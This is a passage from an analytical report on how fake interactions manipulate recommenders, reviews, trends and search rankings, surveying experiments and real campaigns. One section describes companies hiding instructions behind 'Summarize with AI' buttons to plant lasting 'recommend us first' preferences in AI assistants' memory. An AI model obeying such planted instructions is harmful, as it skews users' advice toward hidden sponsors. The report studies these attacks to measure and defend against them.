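Yang, Gong and Cai say they knew of no way to get their results without affecting real systems. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and said the main risk was that users would see some items because of the attack. Zhang and colleagues ran their profile pollution on accounts they had created, so other users were not involved. Xing and colleagues used new accounts and volunteers, and note that their tests were too small to make YouTube treat their uploaded video as generally popular. These precautions protect the public but also keep *g* close to zero.

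Short tests can also be too weak statistically to show whether a boost is shrinking or growing. For example, after two weeks, a boost that shrinks by 2% a week stands at 96% of its original size, and one that grows by 2% a week stands at 104%. If ordinary changes in an item's popularity add random variation with a standard deviation of half the boost, and researchers compare 20 promoted items with 20 similar ones, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is too small to detect. After eight weeks, the boosts stand at 85% and 117%, and the gap is about twice the standard error. That would still be only marginally detectable, and the test would leave 20 false promotions in front of the public for two months.

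Outsiders also can't see the service's records of who saw an item and who clicked. They can check a recommendation list from their own accounts, but they can't tell whether a target item stays on it because of genuine clicks, slow updates or old fake visits. And if they report the weakness promptly, as good practice requires, the company may fix it before they can see how long the attack's effects last.

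In a larger test in 2025, NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications centre, bought over 100,000 fake likes, views and other interactions on seven platforms. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, it checked four weeks later how much of this activity remained. That does not measure whether recommendations had changed.

### An experiment that needed the platform

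A platform can track every step from exposure to later recommendations. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed an experiment that one of China's largest short-video apps ran in 2022. The experiment artificially boosted certain videos for a limited time, though it was not an attack.

The videos showed celebrities telling people to go to sleep. For one week, the app raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received one of the videos.

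The campaign backfired. Late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75% higher than in the control group that week, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use was about 2% higher at first and 0.8% to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks, and then the difference disappeared. The share of celebrity entertainment in people's feeds was 1.5% higher in relative terms during the campaign and 0.6% higher on average over the following eight weeks. Games, a related category, stayed almost 4% higher throughout.

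Luo and colleagues argue that people wanted celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated, and that it learned this from their responses to the boost. If so, a brief push can change recommendations for weeks through genuine interactions alone. But the effect on use faded, so this is evidence of persistence and not of compounding. The researchers considered whether the videos had worked as advertising and changed what people wanted. The feed shifted towards related categories, which is some evidence that the recommender learned, but more late-night viewing could also change the mix by itself if people watch different things at night.

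Fake profiles affect other users through what the recommender learns from them, and the experiment could not measure this kind of shared learning. Both groups used the same recommender, so anything it learned about the reminder videos in general could have reached the control group as well, and comparing the groups cancels it out. To measure it, a platform would have to randomise items instead of users, boosting some, leaving similar ones alone and following both after the boost ends.

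## Randomised experiments with false popularity

Social scientists have randomised items in this way for decades, mostly without recommenders in mind. They give some songs, comments or petitions a false sign of popularity, leave similar ones alone, and measure how real people respond. Because they choose the boosted items at random, differences in quality are unlikely to explain a later gap between the groups.

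False popularity can attract genuine interactions because people may trust a high count of votes or downloads, or because more people may see an item that is placed more prominently on the page. A poisoned recommender works mainly through placement, while most of these experiments test the effect of counts or mix the two effects.

### An inverted music chart

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, ran an online music market in which 12,207 people could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site listed the songs in order of popularity, with the number of earlier downloads beside each. In two runs, after a start-up period, the researchers reversed the chart by swapping the positions and counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and 47th, and so on. Later downloads added to these false counts. The researchers measured each song's appeal by its downloads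 in another group, which saw no counts.

For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false chart also reduced total downloads, presumably because it steered people towards songs they liked less.

In a later reanalysis, *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) examined how far the correction went by comparing the two songs in each swapped pair. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had put the less appealing song ahead. That song's lead shrank in all 20 pairs, and in most of them the more appealing song got more downloads after the swap. The swap had moved the original number one to the bottom of a page that participants had to scroll down. Among the second half of participants, it still got more downloads than the song that had taken its place, by 75 to 74 in one run and 99 to 58 in the other.

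The two analyses are compatible. A promoted song can have more downloads than it would have had without the inversion while steadily losing ground to the song it displaced, which means the effect of the inversion can persist without compounding. Both runs ended while the chart was still moving back towards its earlier order, so nobody knows whether the middling songs would have returned to their old places.

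Van de Rijt also reanalysed two music-market experiments with true download counts, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. The results suggest that layout affects how quickly people correct a chance lead. In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The correlation between popularity and appeal averaged 0.63 in the first half of downloads and 0.78 in the second, close to the 0.79 expected if people had chosen independently. In the other, the site sorted the songs by popularity in a single column, and the correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, below the 0.75 expected from independent choices. Sorting by popularity seems to have slowed the correction, though the change from grid to column may have contributed.

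The recovery of the best songs probably also depended on what the chart counted. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) modelled the music-market data as two decisions, whether to try a song and whether to download it. Other people's choices affected only the first. People who tried a falsely promoted song then judged it for themselves, and only downloads raised its count. A recommender that learns from clicks or plays would count the decision to try a song, so it would have less protection against songs that people try and dislike.

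### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested a much smaller manipulation on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the researchers randomly gave one up-vote to 4,049 new comments and one down-vote to 1,942, and left 95,290 alone. The site did not sort comments by popularity, so a fake vote changed the score readers saw but not the comment's position.

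MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the fake up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the final score by 25% on average. Readers voted these comments down about as often as the others, so they did not correct the false praise. The comments in the experiment received about three ratings each, so the 25% gain was less than one extra vote per comment.

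The fake down-vote attracted more down-votes but even more up-votes, and the final scores did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, explains that some people joined in the criticism while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out.

Part of the asymmetry may come from how people normally vote. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarises the researchers' explanation that a fake vote of either kind brought out more voters, and that voters on this site generally preferred to vote up. Suppose, for example, that a comment would normally get ten votes, that any fake vote draws two more, and that the fake vote also moves the share of up-votes by five percentage points in its own direction.

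| | Genuine votes | Share of up-votes | Up-votes minus down-votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake vote | 10 | 80% | 6.0 |
| Fake up-vote | 12 | 85% | 8.4 |
| Fake down-vote | 12 | 75% | 6.0 |

Both fake votes sway opinion equally here, but only the false praise changes the result, because most of the extra voters are friendly. On a site where people often vote down, false criticism could do more damage. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music market, told MIT News that the asymmetry might be specific to a site with a positive bias. Muchnik and colleagues found that false praise attracted more praise for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but they detected no such effect for economics, IT, general news or "fun".

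Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit and found a different pattern. Over five months in 2013 and 2014, their program cast random votes on about 62,000 posts and 68,000 comments. Four days after each vote, they recorded the score, subtracted their own vote, and compared the results with the scores of posts and comments the program had not voted on.

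| | Effect of a fake up-vote on the final score | Effect of a fake down-vote on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Comments | No significant gain in the average | −37.4% |

A few hits dominate these averages, since at least half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less.

Reddit ranks posts by score, so a fake vote also changes how many people see a post. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for posts to this extra visibility. They suspect that the large loss for comments has a similar cause. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and in a long thread a single down-vote might push a new comment out of view. The researchers did not record the comments' positions, so they could not check this.

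If they are right, readers can correct false criticism only while they can still see its target. Correction would then fail against a demotion attack that pushes an item off people's recommendation lists, because few users would see the item and be able to defend it. Reddit users can also vote down an overpraised post, but shoppers looking at an "also viewed" list can often do little except ignore an item.

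### Small gifts and larger ones

Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave arbitrary early success to people on four platforms. The researchers donated to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, rated reviews as "very helpful" on Epinions, gave awards to productive Wikipedia editors, and signed petitions on Change.org. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, quotes their finding that 70% of Kickstarter projects that received a donation from the researchers went on to attract others, compared with 39% of the rest. The gaps between recipients and non-recipients on Kickstarter, Epinions and Wikipedia lasted until observation ended, after two weeks for Epinions and a month for Wikipedia.

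Larger gifts did not produce proportionally larger effects. In a second Kickstarter test, 32% of projects with no gift attracted a donor. One donation of 1% of the funding goal raised this to 74%, and four such donations raised it to 87%, which was not significantly higher. According to van de Rijt's later analysis, the gifts did not noticeably change how many projects reached their goal. On Epinions, reviews with four gift ratings received 9% fewer further ratings than those with one.

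This suggests that the first few fake interactions on a new item are worth far more to an attacker than later ones. It also means that the simple decay model is wrong to treat *g*, the number of genuine interactions that each stored interaction attracts, as constant. *g* may be high for an item with no history and then fall quickly, in which case a boost would jump at the start and level off even if nobody ran out of money or interest.

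The petition test was inconclusive. Petitions given 12 signatures received 2.32 more on average and the others 1.74, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own about economic inequality, each starting with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. These numbers were too low to get a petition onto the site's list of popular petitions, so the only difference was the count that visitors saw. The average number of further signatures, excluding people who signed more than one of the petitions, rose from 0.47 for petitions starting with 5 signatures to 0.81 for those starting with 59.

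The effect is real, but it takes about 150 gift signatures to gain one additional signature. The next table compares the experiments on a common scale.

| Experiment | False signal | Extra genuine responses per fake one |
|---|---|---|
| Epinions, 2014 | One "very helpful" rating | 3.5 |
| Kickstarter, 2014 | One donation | 1.4 |
| News site, 2013 | One up-vote | Under 1 |
| Change.org, 2014 | 12 signatures | 0.05 (not significant) |
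| Change.org, 2016 | 5 to 59 signatures | 0.006 |

These are totals for the whole observation period, not weekly rates. The first two rows would imply runaway growth if every genuine response drew in others at the same rate as the fake one, but the tests with larger gifts suggest that this doesn't happen. The last row gives the cleanest estimate of the effect of a visible count without added exposure, which is close to zero.

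### Field experiments from 2026

Recent experiments are consistent with these mixed results. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), researchers paid Facebook to show posts to new audiences, some with two comments already on them and some with none. The comments increased engagement by 0.065 percentage points, a relative increase of 13%, or roughly one extra response for every 1,500 people who saw a post.

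In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used accounts that appeared to be humans or bots to give Reddit users symbolic awards. Each award came with either praise or an explanation that the recipient had won a random draw. The awards did not make recipients more active or increase the impact of what they did next. When a bot explained that the award was random, activity and impact could fall.

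False popularity can also change what people contribute. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave random up-votes to new questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. The final sample had 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 18.4% of users whose question got a fake vote had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. This effect was still significant after 12 weeks. Users who got a fake vote were also more likely to ask another question, but that effect had faded by then. A second fake vote did not increase either effect.

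On Stack Overflow, a vote both encourages the author and moves the question up the rankings. Wachs and colleagues estimate that encouragement explains most of the increase in questions authors asked, while a substantial part of the increase in answers they gave came through visibility, as more people saw the original question, somebody answered it, and the author then helped others. A boost on a video service might also lead a creator to upload more, which would give the recommender more of that creator's material to promote. Experiments that follow only the boosted item would not measure this effect.

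### When people can tell what is good

People resist false popularity better when they can judge quality for themselves. Van de Rijt reanalysed a 2009 wine tasting by Willer and colleagues in which participants saw four invented ratings before giving their own. Two wines were identical, and 66% of people ranked them in the order of the invented ratings, compared with the 50% expected if the ratings had no influence. A third was the same wine with vinegar added. Its invented ratings were higher than those of one of the clean wines, but only 17% of people ranked it higher.

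According to van de Rijt, when a share *x* of past choices has gone to the worse of two options, its false lead can last only if the next person picks it with a probability of at least *x*. In Pólya's urn, that probability is exactly *x*. In the experiments that van de Rijt reviewed, it was lower. For example, when 90% of earlier participants in one laboratory game had chosen wrongly, 77% of those who came next did the same. Earlier choices had a strong influence, but each new group still reduced the overall share of wrong choices.

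Most of those experiments stopped too early to show where the process ends, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people. Participants chose between paired options, with seven pairs in total, including two wallpapers, two pieces of music and two election candidates. When no counts of earlier choices were shown, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option in each pair. Most participants saw false starting counts that gave this option about 93% of earlier choices. The first hundred of them picked it about half the time, and as the counts evened out, later participants picked it less. By the end, the option preferred without counts had the majority in all seven pairs.

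### Choosing only from what is shown

In all seven of those contests, people could see both options and choose either. For a smaller group of about 550 people, van de Rijt made exposure depend on popularity too. The program drew two earlier choices at random. If they were the same, it recorded that option again without asking anyone. Otherwise, a participant chose between the two options, still seeing the counts.

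Let *c* be the probability that a person with a real choice picks the worse option. The probability that the next recorded choice goes to it is then

*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*c*

The first term covers draws in which both earlier choices were for the worse option, and the second covers mixed draws. Their sum is larger than *x* if *c* is above one half and smaller if *c* is below it. For the election candidates and a set of environmental proposals, participants picked the worse option 54% and 55% of the time, and its false lead persisted. Without counts, those figures were 40% and 31%. In the other five pairs, *c* was between 35% and 43%, so the false lead should eventually disappear.

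But the better option can take a very long time to catch up. If *x* is 0.93 and *c* is 0.4, the next recorded choice goes to the worse option 91.7% of the time, compared with about half the time when people could choose freely. If *c* stayed at 0.4, the total number of choices would have to grow about 400,000-fold before the two options drew level. Limited exposure can make a false lead practically permanent even when most people who see both options prefer the better one.

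This condition most resembles a poisoned recommender, but it is harsher because real lists have more than two places and people can search for what they don't see. Each pair also had only one run, so luck may have decided which false leads persisted.

A poisoned recommender may rank an item higher without showing anyone a false count. Users would then have no popularity signal to follow, which removes the effect that most of these experiments measured, but they would also see fewer alternatives. The researchers boosted random posts and comments, and on Epinions only reviews they already considered very helpful. An attacker may instead promote something people dislike, in which case the extra exposure would attract fewer genuine interactions than these results suggest.

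## Manipulation observed on working platforms

Real attackers often choose to promote things that people dislike once they have them. Sellers of poor products buy reviews, betting sites buy places on lists of trending topics, and propagandists buy views. Researchers who observe these campaigns from outside can study real attackers, users and ranking systems together, but they can't see how the same items would have ranked without the attack.

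Counts of fake accounts, reviews or posts measure only activity. View counts and list positions are closer to measuring exposure, although attackers can fake views too. To show that an attack changed a ranking, a researcher also has to show that the item would not have ranked as high without it. News reports often treat a large amount of fake activity as proof that a ranking changed.

### Five-star reviews for a refund

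*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers bought five-star reviews. The sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which averaged about 16,000 members. A recruit searched Amazon for keywords the seller supplied, found the product, bought it, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. Sellers didn't send a direct link because Amazon might have noticed, so each fake review came with a search and a purchase, which a ranking system could also learn from.

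Research assistants working for He and colleagues picked products from the groups between October 2019 and June 2020. The team treated a seller's first and last recruiting posts for a product as the start and end of the buying. Half of these campaigns lasted six days or less, though the average was 23 days.

The table converts their main estimates into percentages. For sales rank and search position, a lower number is better, so a minus sign means an improvement. The first two columns of figures use the eight weeks before the first recruiting post as their baseline, and the last two use roughly the four weeks before the last recruiting post.

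| | First two weeks of buying | Next few weeks | First weeks after the last post | Later, up to two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | +0.11 stars | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.16 stars |
| New reviews per week | +56% | +38% | +6% | −21% |
| Sales rank | −23% | −22% | −5% | +9% |
| Position in search results | −34% | −35% | −16% | −13% |

Ratings fell first, returning to about their old level within two to four weeks of the start of recruiting. Sales peaked in the week of the last recruiting post and then declined. The number of new reviews began to fall a week or two later, perhaps because paid reviews were still arriving. Sellers typically asked recruits to wait ten days after buying before posting a review.

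According to He and colleagues, the extra sales did not sustain themselves. This is the best observational evidence against compounding, because it comes from many products, real customers and a period after most of the buying had stopped.

Search position stopped improving after the campaign but had not substantially worsened two months later, even though sales were falling and Amazon was deleting many of the reviews. He et al. infer that sales fell because of worse ratings, not because fewer people saw the products.

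Buyers' complaints support that explanation. The share of one-star reviews rose after the campaigns. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the seller began buying reviews, one-star ratings made up more than 20% of new ratings two months after the buying ended. When He and colleagues trained a program to tell one-star reviews written before a campaign from those written after it, words such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money" pointed to the later ones. The added exposure had brought in genuine customers, but many of them left bad reviews.

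The search position may have held up for other reasons. Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during the campaigns, and they advertised even more afterwards. Sales from the advertisements could have supported the products' unpaid positions. Some sellers may also have kept buying reviews in groups that the researchers weren't watching.

The decline in sales is also open to question. Half of the campaigns lasted less than a week, so the four weeks before the last post include a good deal of time before the buying began. Sales of these products were already falling before their sellers used fake reviews, and might have kept falling without them. A product that returns to its old sales level could therefore still be selling more than it would have without the campaign.

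### An accidental control group

In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The purge targeted reviewers rather than products. Most affected reviewers lost all their reviews, while 93% of affected products lost less than a fifth of theirs. Some sellers happened to start recruiting reviewers around that date, and their products gained few or no reviews. These products provide a way to estimate what would have happened to the others without fake reviews.

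He and colleagues compared 48 of these unlucky products with 987 similar ones from other weeks. The unlucky products' sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the others' improved by about 16%. The fake reviews thus made the sales rank number about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. They found no such gap when they repeated the test with false purge dates four weeks earlier and four weeks later.

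The raw sales figures include the recruits' own purchases. Average sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20, while weekly reviews nearly doubled from about six, so the fake purchases behind the extra reviews would more than account for the extra sales. This comparison is rough because the sales figures cover only some of the products. The purge test helps with this problem because sellers in both groups were recruiting buyers. Unless the purge scared recruits away, the fake purchases should largely cancel out, leaving the effect of the reviews themselves.

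The test covers only about four weeks after the first recruiting post, so it shows that the boost was real but not how long it lasted. The purge also coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns. The method corrects for changes that affected all products equally in a given week, but not for sudden increases in demand for particular products, such as hair clippers.

New products gained the most. About a tenth of the sample had been on sale for four months or less and had at most eight reviews. A few weeks into the campaign, these products' sales rank number was about 43% lower than before, compared with 20% lower for the rest. This fits the urn model's prediction that fake interactions have the most influence when an item has few real ones.

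He et al. describe a similar drop-off for new products once the buying stopped, but their estimates don't clearly show one. More than two weeks after the last post, the new products' sales rank was about 2% better than in the baseline weeks. The margin of error is wide enough to include both a lasting gain and the 9% decline of the other products.

Sellers can profit even if the boost is brief. He and colleagues calculate how many extra genuine sales pay for one fake review. For a product on which Amazon charges 8% commission, the number is

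(1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

where λ is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, one fake review pays for itself with 2.4 extra sales. If it costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. When λ is above about 0.63, less than one extra sale is enough. A seller with such a margin can make money from a boost that dies out almost at once, and then buy another. Products that are cheap to make have the most to gain, which may help to explain the complaints about quality.

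### Trends made from deleted tweets

On Twitter (now X), attackers deleted their own fake posts, usually before the posts had taken effect. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, studied this tactic in Turkey, where agencies sold places on the trending topics list. They signed up a new account for a free-followers scheme that they suspected of stealing passwords. Over the next six months, somebody else used the account to post and quickly delete 563 tweets containing phrases that were about to trend.

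In each attack, hundreds of accounts posted the target phrase within a few minutes, adding random dictionary words to get past the spam filter. One such tweet translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The attackers then deleted the tweets, typically within ten minutes. Twitter updated its trends list every five minutes, and the phrase appeared on it. Anyone who clicked on the phrase found none of the fake tweets, so the customer who had paid for the trend could be the first to post under it.

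A phrase could trend after its fake tweets were deleted because Twitter counted recent tweets without checking whether they still existed. In 1,166 of 1,650 cases (71%), every fake tweet in the researchers' sample was deleted before the phrase entered the top 50.

Elmas and colleagues searched a 1% sample of all tweets for groups of deleted tweets made of random words. They found 32,895 attacked trends and about 108,000 accounts involved between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, attacked phrases filled almost half of the top five places on Turkey's trends list on an average day. The researchers estimate that about 95% of attacks got their phrase onto the list, though attacks too small to show up in the sample may have failed more often.

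There is unusually strong evidence that the attacks, rather than genuine interest, put these phrases on the trending list. In about nine out of ten cases, deleted tweets made up at least half of the tweets about the phrase before it trended. Attacked phrases also reached the list about five minutes after the typical tweet about them, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.

Attacked phrases stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for other phrases that entered the top ten. This difference is harder to interpret because, as Elmas and colleagues suggest, the size of the first burst, further attacks and interest from real users could all have contributed.

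Three hashtags promoted by bots had different outcomes. One advertised a café, and only the bots ever used it, so it needed repeated attacks to stay visible. Another was a slogan for a candidate in Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election, which popular accounts adopted after the attack. The third, from September 2018, meant "Syrians get out" and caused a public controversy, drawing mostly negative attention.

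The café's experience was probably common. Of the 6,566 attacked phrases that trended in 2019, about a third advertised things like betting sites and fake followers, and real users rarely tweeted about them.

The anti-Syrian hashtag shows that hostile responses can prolong a boost. An unhappy Amazon buyer leaves a one-star review, which counts against the product, but a Twitter user who condemns a hashtag usually has to type it, and the system may count that tweet as further interest. Whether public dislike ends or extends a false boost therefore depends partly on how the service records that dislike.

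These trends typically lasted hours at most, and no model had to learn from the fake tweets. Twitter could have fixed the counting error by lowering a phrase's rank for each deleted tweet. Elmas and colleagues note that Reddit ranks threads by their current votes, so withdrawing fake votes there should also remove their effect. But even on a service that subtracts deleted posts, a phrase could keep trending if enough real people had started using it.

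Several academic studies treated the anti-Syrian hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public feeling because the tweets that started the trend had been deleted. Researchers who study only the surviving data can mistake real users' responses to an attack for the cause of an item's popularity.

### Views without an audience

A campaign on X in autumn 2026 had high view counts but drew almost no visible response. Bloomberg analysed 130 fake videos and newspaper pages about the US midterm elections, which a Russian-backed network published between September 10 and October 9. According to UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*, some posts gained up to 200,000 views in the first hour and then abruptly stopped gaining any. One video had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts.

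The researchers Bloomberg consulted took the sudden stop in views as a sign of bots. Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin* reports that genuine views usually follow a smoother curve. Many of the accounts had few followers and had been inactive for years. Most of the fakes did not spread widely.

These numbers are evidence of fake activity, but not that X recommended the videos to anyone, because bots may have requested them directly. If X's recommender did treat the views as ordinary showings, two likes from 155,300 views would be a very low rate, about one in 78,000. A model that predicts engagement could learn from this to show the video less. Buying views without matching likes might therefore hurt a post, although outsiders can't tell whether X filters out such views before training.

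Another Russian operation appeared to reach more people. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two fake videos about a US Senate candidate that a little-known account posted on X in October. A network of 15 suspected bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and others began to spread their posts. One of the two videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours.

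The three large accounts could have supplied much of the audience directly through their followers, so this may not be a case of the recommender amplifying a small push. Researchers said that these accounts had spread the same operation's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships on X. To separate the explanations, X would have to report how many views came from followers, from recommendations to strangers and from bots. The case is also a limited test of persistence, because within about a day X had suspended the original poster and one of the large accounts, and the other two large accounts had removed their posts.

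### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December. Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024) report that, according to declassified Romanian intelligence documents, more than 25,000 TikTok accounts took part in a coordinated campaign, and that support for Georgescu rose from 5% to 23% in three weeks.

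VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published an analysis in February 2025. According to Spotmedia's *France*, VIGINUM described how several thousand accounts worked together to artificially raise Georgescu's visibility. It also found that the campaign had used influencers. Brussels Signal (2025) reports that VIGINUM accused "malicious actors" of hijacking recommendation algorithms and warned influencers that foreign actors could hire them through commercial middlemen.

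Both accounts describe substantial coordinated activity. But the rise from 5% to 23% measures political support, which could have grown for several reasons. Influencers' own followers would have seen the videos without any change in the rankings. Paid advertisements and other social networks also carried the campaign. Some voters may have liked what they saw, and earlier polls may have underestimated Georgescu's support.

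Some of the accounts also belonged to real people. VSquare describes a network of activists who coordinated on Telegram and Discord and commented from their own TikTok accounts. Their comments may have been sincere, but a recommender that learns from comments would probably respond the same way to sincere activists, paid commenters and bots. If TikTok deleted only the fake accounts, the activists' contribution would remain.

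TikTok could estimate the fake accounts' immediate effect on the rankings by removing the suspect interactions from a copy of its November 2024 data and recalculating who would have been shown Georgescu's videos. The later effect would be harder to estimate, because it depends on which real users would never have watched his videos, commented on them or searched for him without the attack.

Regulators can demand records that outsiders don't have. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its handling of election risks, including the manipulation of its recommender. To study persistence, investigators would need TikTok's records of how often it recommended the videos before, during and after the suspect activity.

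Romania held the election again in May 2025. In five weeks of monitoring before the vote, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 suspicious TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties. Deceptive activity had continued, but the count doesn't show whether any boost from 2024 had lasted, because new accounts would produce the same kind of count even if every earlier effect had disappeared.

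### Hacked sites in search results

Manipulated search results can persist for reasons unrelated to learning from clicks. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) examined criminals who hacked websites that already ranked well on Google, such as a university's. The hacked site redirected people who clicked on it in the search results through an intermediary to an unlicensed pharmacy. It could work normally for other visitors, so its owner often noticed nothing.

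Such an attack can use a ranking that the site earned honestly, and it doesn't need customers to respond favourably. The advantage may last as long as the site stays infected and Google keeps listing it. Leontiadis and colleagues also distinguish sites whose listings outlasted the active attack. These sites still appeared in the results but no longer redirected visitors to a pharmacy, possibly because their owners had cleaned them.

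The researchers collected results for 218 drug-related searches between April 2010 and September 2013, along with 600 searches on other subjects such as software and gambling. The share of results involved in these attacks rose from around 30% in late 2010 to a peak of nearly 60% in late 2012. Over the whole period, the median time owners took to clean an infected site fell from around 30 days to around 15.

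The problem grew even as infections became shorter, because the criminals hacked more sites. The number of infected sites at any one time is roughly the number of new infections per day multiplied by the average number of days each one lasts. With 10 new infections a day lasting an average of 30 days, 300 sites are infected at once. If owners halve the clean-up time, the criminals need 20 new infections a day to stay at 300. Someone who looked only at the total could mistake these new infections for a lasting effect of the original attacks.

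Part of the measured rise may come from changes in the data collection. In April 2012, the researchers improved their software to detect more advanced redirects, and the share peaked later that year. Google's new limits had also forced them to reduce the number of results they collected per search from 64 to between 16 and 32. If hacked sites were more common near the top of the results, this change alone would have raised their share.

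Wang, Savage and Voelker (*Juice*, 2013) infiltrated a network of hacked sites that was manipulating search rankings. The network was fairly small and its membership changed little over time, which they took as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

Companies have also tried to plant lasting preferences in AI assistants. Microsoft caught companies from 14 industries hiding instructions for the assistants behind ordinary-looking "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Some of the instructions were to recommend the company first. Free software made the links behind these buttons easy to produce.

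If the assistant obeys, it may consult the stored instruction in that user's later conversations, so the effect resembles profile pollution. The instruction could influence advice for months, but using it wouldn't normally strengthen it. It might if the assistant recorded each resulting purchase as a further sign that the user trusted the company.

Microsoft counted manipulation attempts but did not measure whether they changed recommendations. Outsiders can test this with assistants by setting up two identical accounts, planting the entry in one, and asking both assistants the same shopping questions over several weeks. They can't make this comparison on Amazon or TikTok.

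## What remains after the fake data is removed

To clean up a poisoned recommender, the operator has to find the fake accounts, delete their interactions, correct the counts and rankings that include them, retrain the model, and decide what to do about the genuine interactions that the attack caused. Part of the boost the attack gave an item can survive each of these steps.

### Finding the fake accounts

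Any fake profile that the operator misses stays in the training data. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) detects fake profiles in two stages. It first flags accounts whose histories are unusually similar to another account's or consist largely of unpopular items. A small language model then uses the titles and descriptions of the items in each flagged history to label the account real or fake. The text is useful because a fake history can look normal in the interaction data even when its titles make little sense together.

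The tests used film ratings, news reading and Amazon clothing reviews, with one fake account for every hundred real users. Across six kinds of attack, the detector found an average of between 99.4% and 100% of the fakes. It wrongly flagged 0.07% of real users in the film data, 0.24% in the news data and 0.51% in the clothing data. It also found at least 96.7% of the fakes from two attacks that were not in its training data.

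None of the attackers adapted to the detector, though. The tests also leave out fake users run by language models, like those of Gu and colleagues, which choose items to suit an invented personality. Accounts like those of the Amazon recruits would also be hard to detect, since they can contain ordinary shopping as well as paid purchases.

An attack can keep much of its effect if an operator misses some of the fake users. In Fang and colleagues' Yelp test, an attack with 5% fake users reached 68.1% of real users, and one with 1% reached 44.2%. An operator who caught four out of five fakes in the larger attack might remove only about a third of its effect. In a smaller attack, though, catching 23 of 58 fakes might cut the hit ratio from 22.6% to 6.4%. These comparisons are rough because the researchers designed each attack for its own size.

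The same problem occurs outside recommender systems. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attack manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without four fifths of the manipulated data did not undo the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the retrained model learns the planted response again from the manipulated data that went undetected.

### Deleted accounts, surviving likes

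Even when a platform finds a fake account, the account's interactions may stay. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports on an experiment by NATO StratCom COE. Between September and November 2025, the team published 126 posts from 28 accounts of its own. It bought 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares on seven platforms, and about 30,000 fake accounts delivered them.

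| Platform | Fake engagement still up after four weeks | Fake accounts gone after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 56% | 55% |
| TikTok | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| VKontakte | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | 100% | 55% |

The report gives two different figures for TikTok's engagement. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed almost all of the fake accounts but left most of their activity. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts but none of their engagement.

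Platforms did better than in 2024, when 62% of the fake engagement on X and 79% on YouTube was still up after four weeks. But when the team reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed fake activity only from the posts the team had pointed out. Attackers can also cheaply replace the engagement they lose, since €10 buys about 156,000 views on X.

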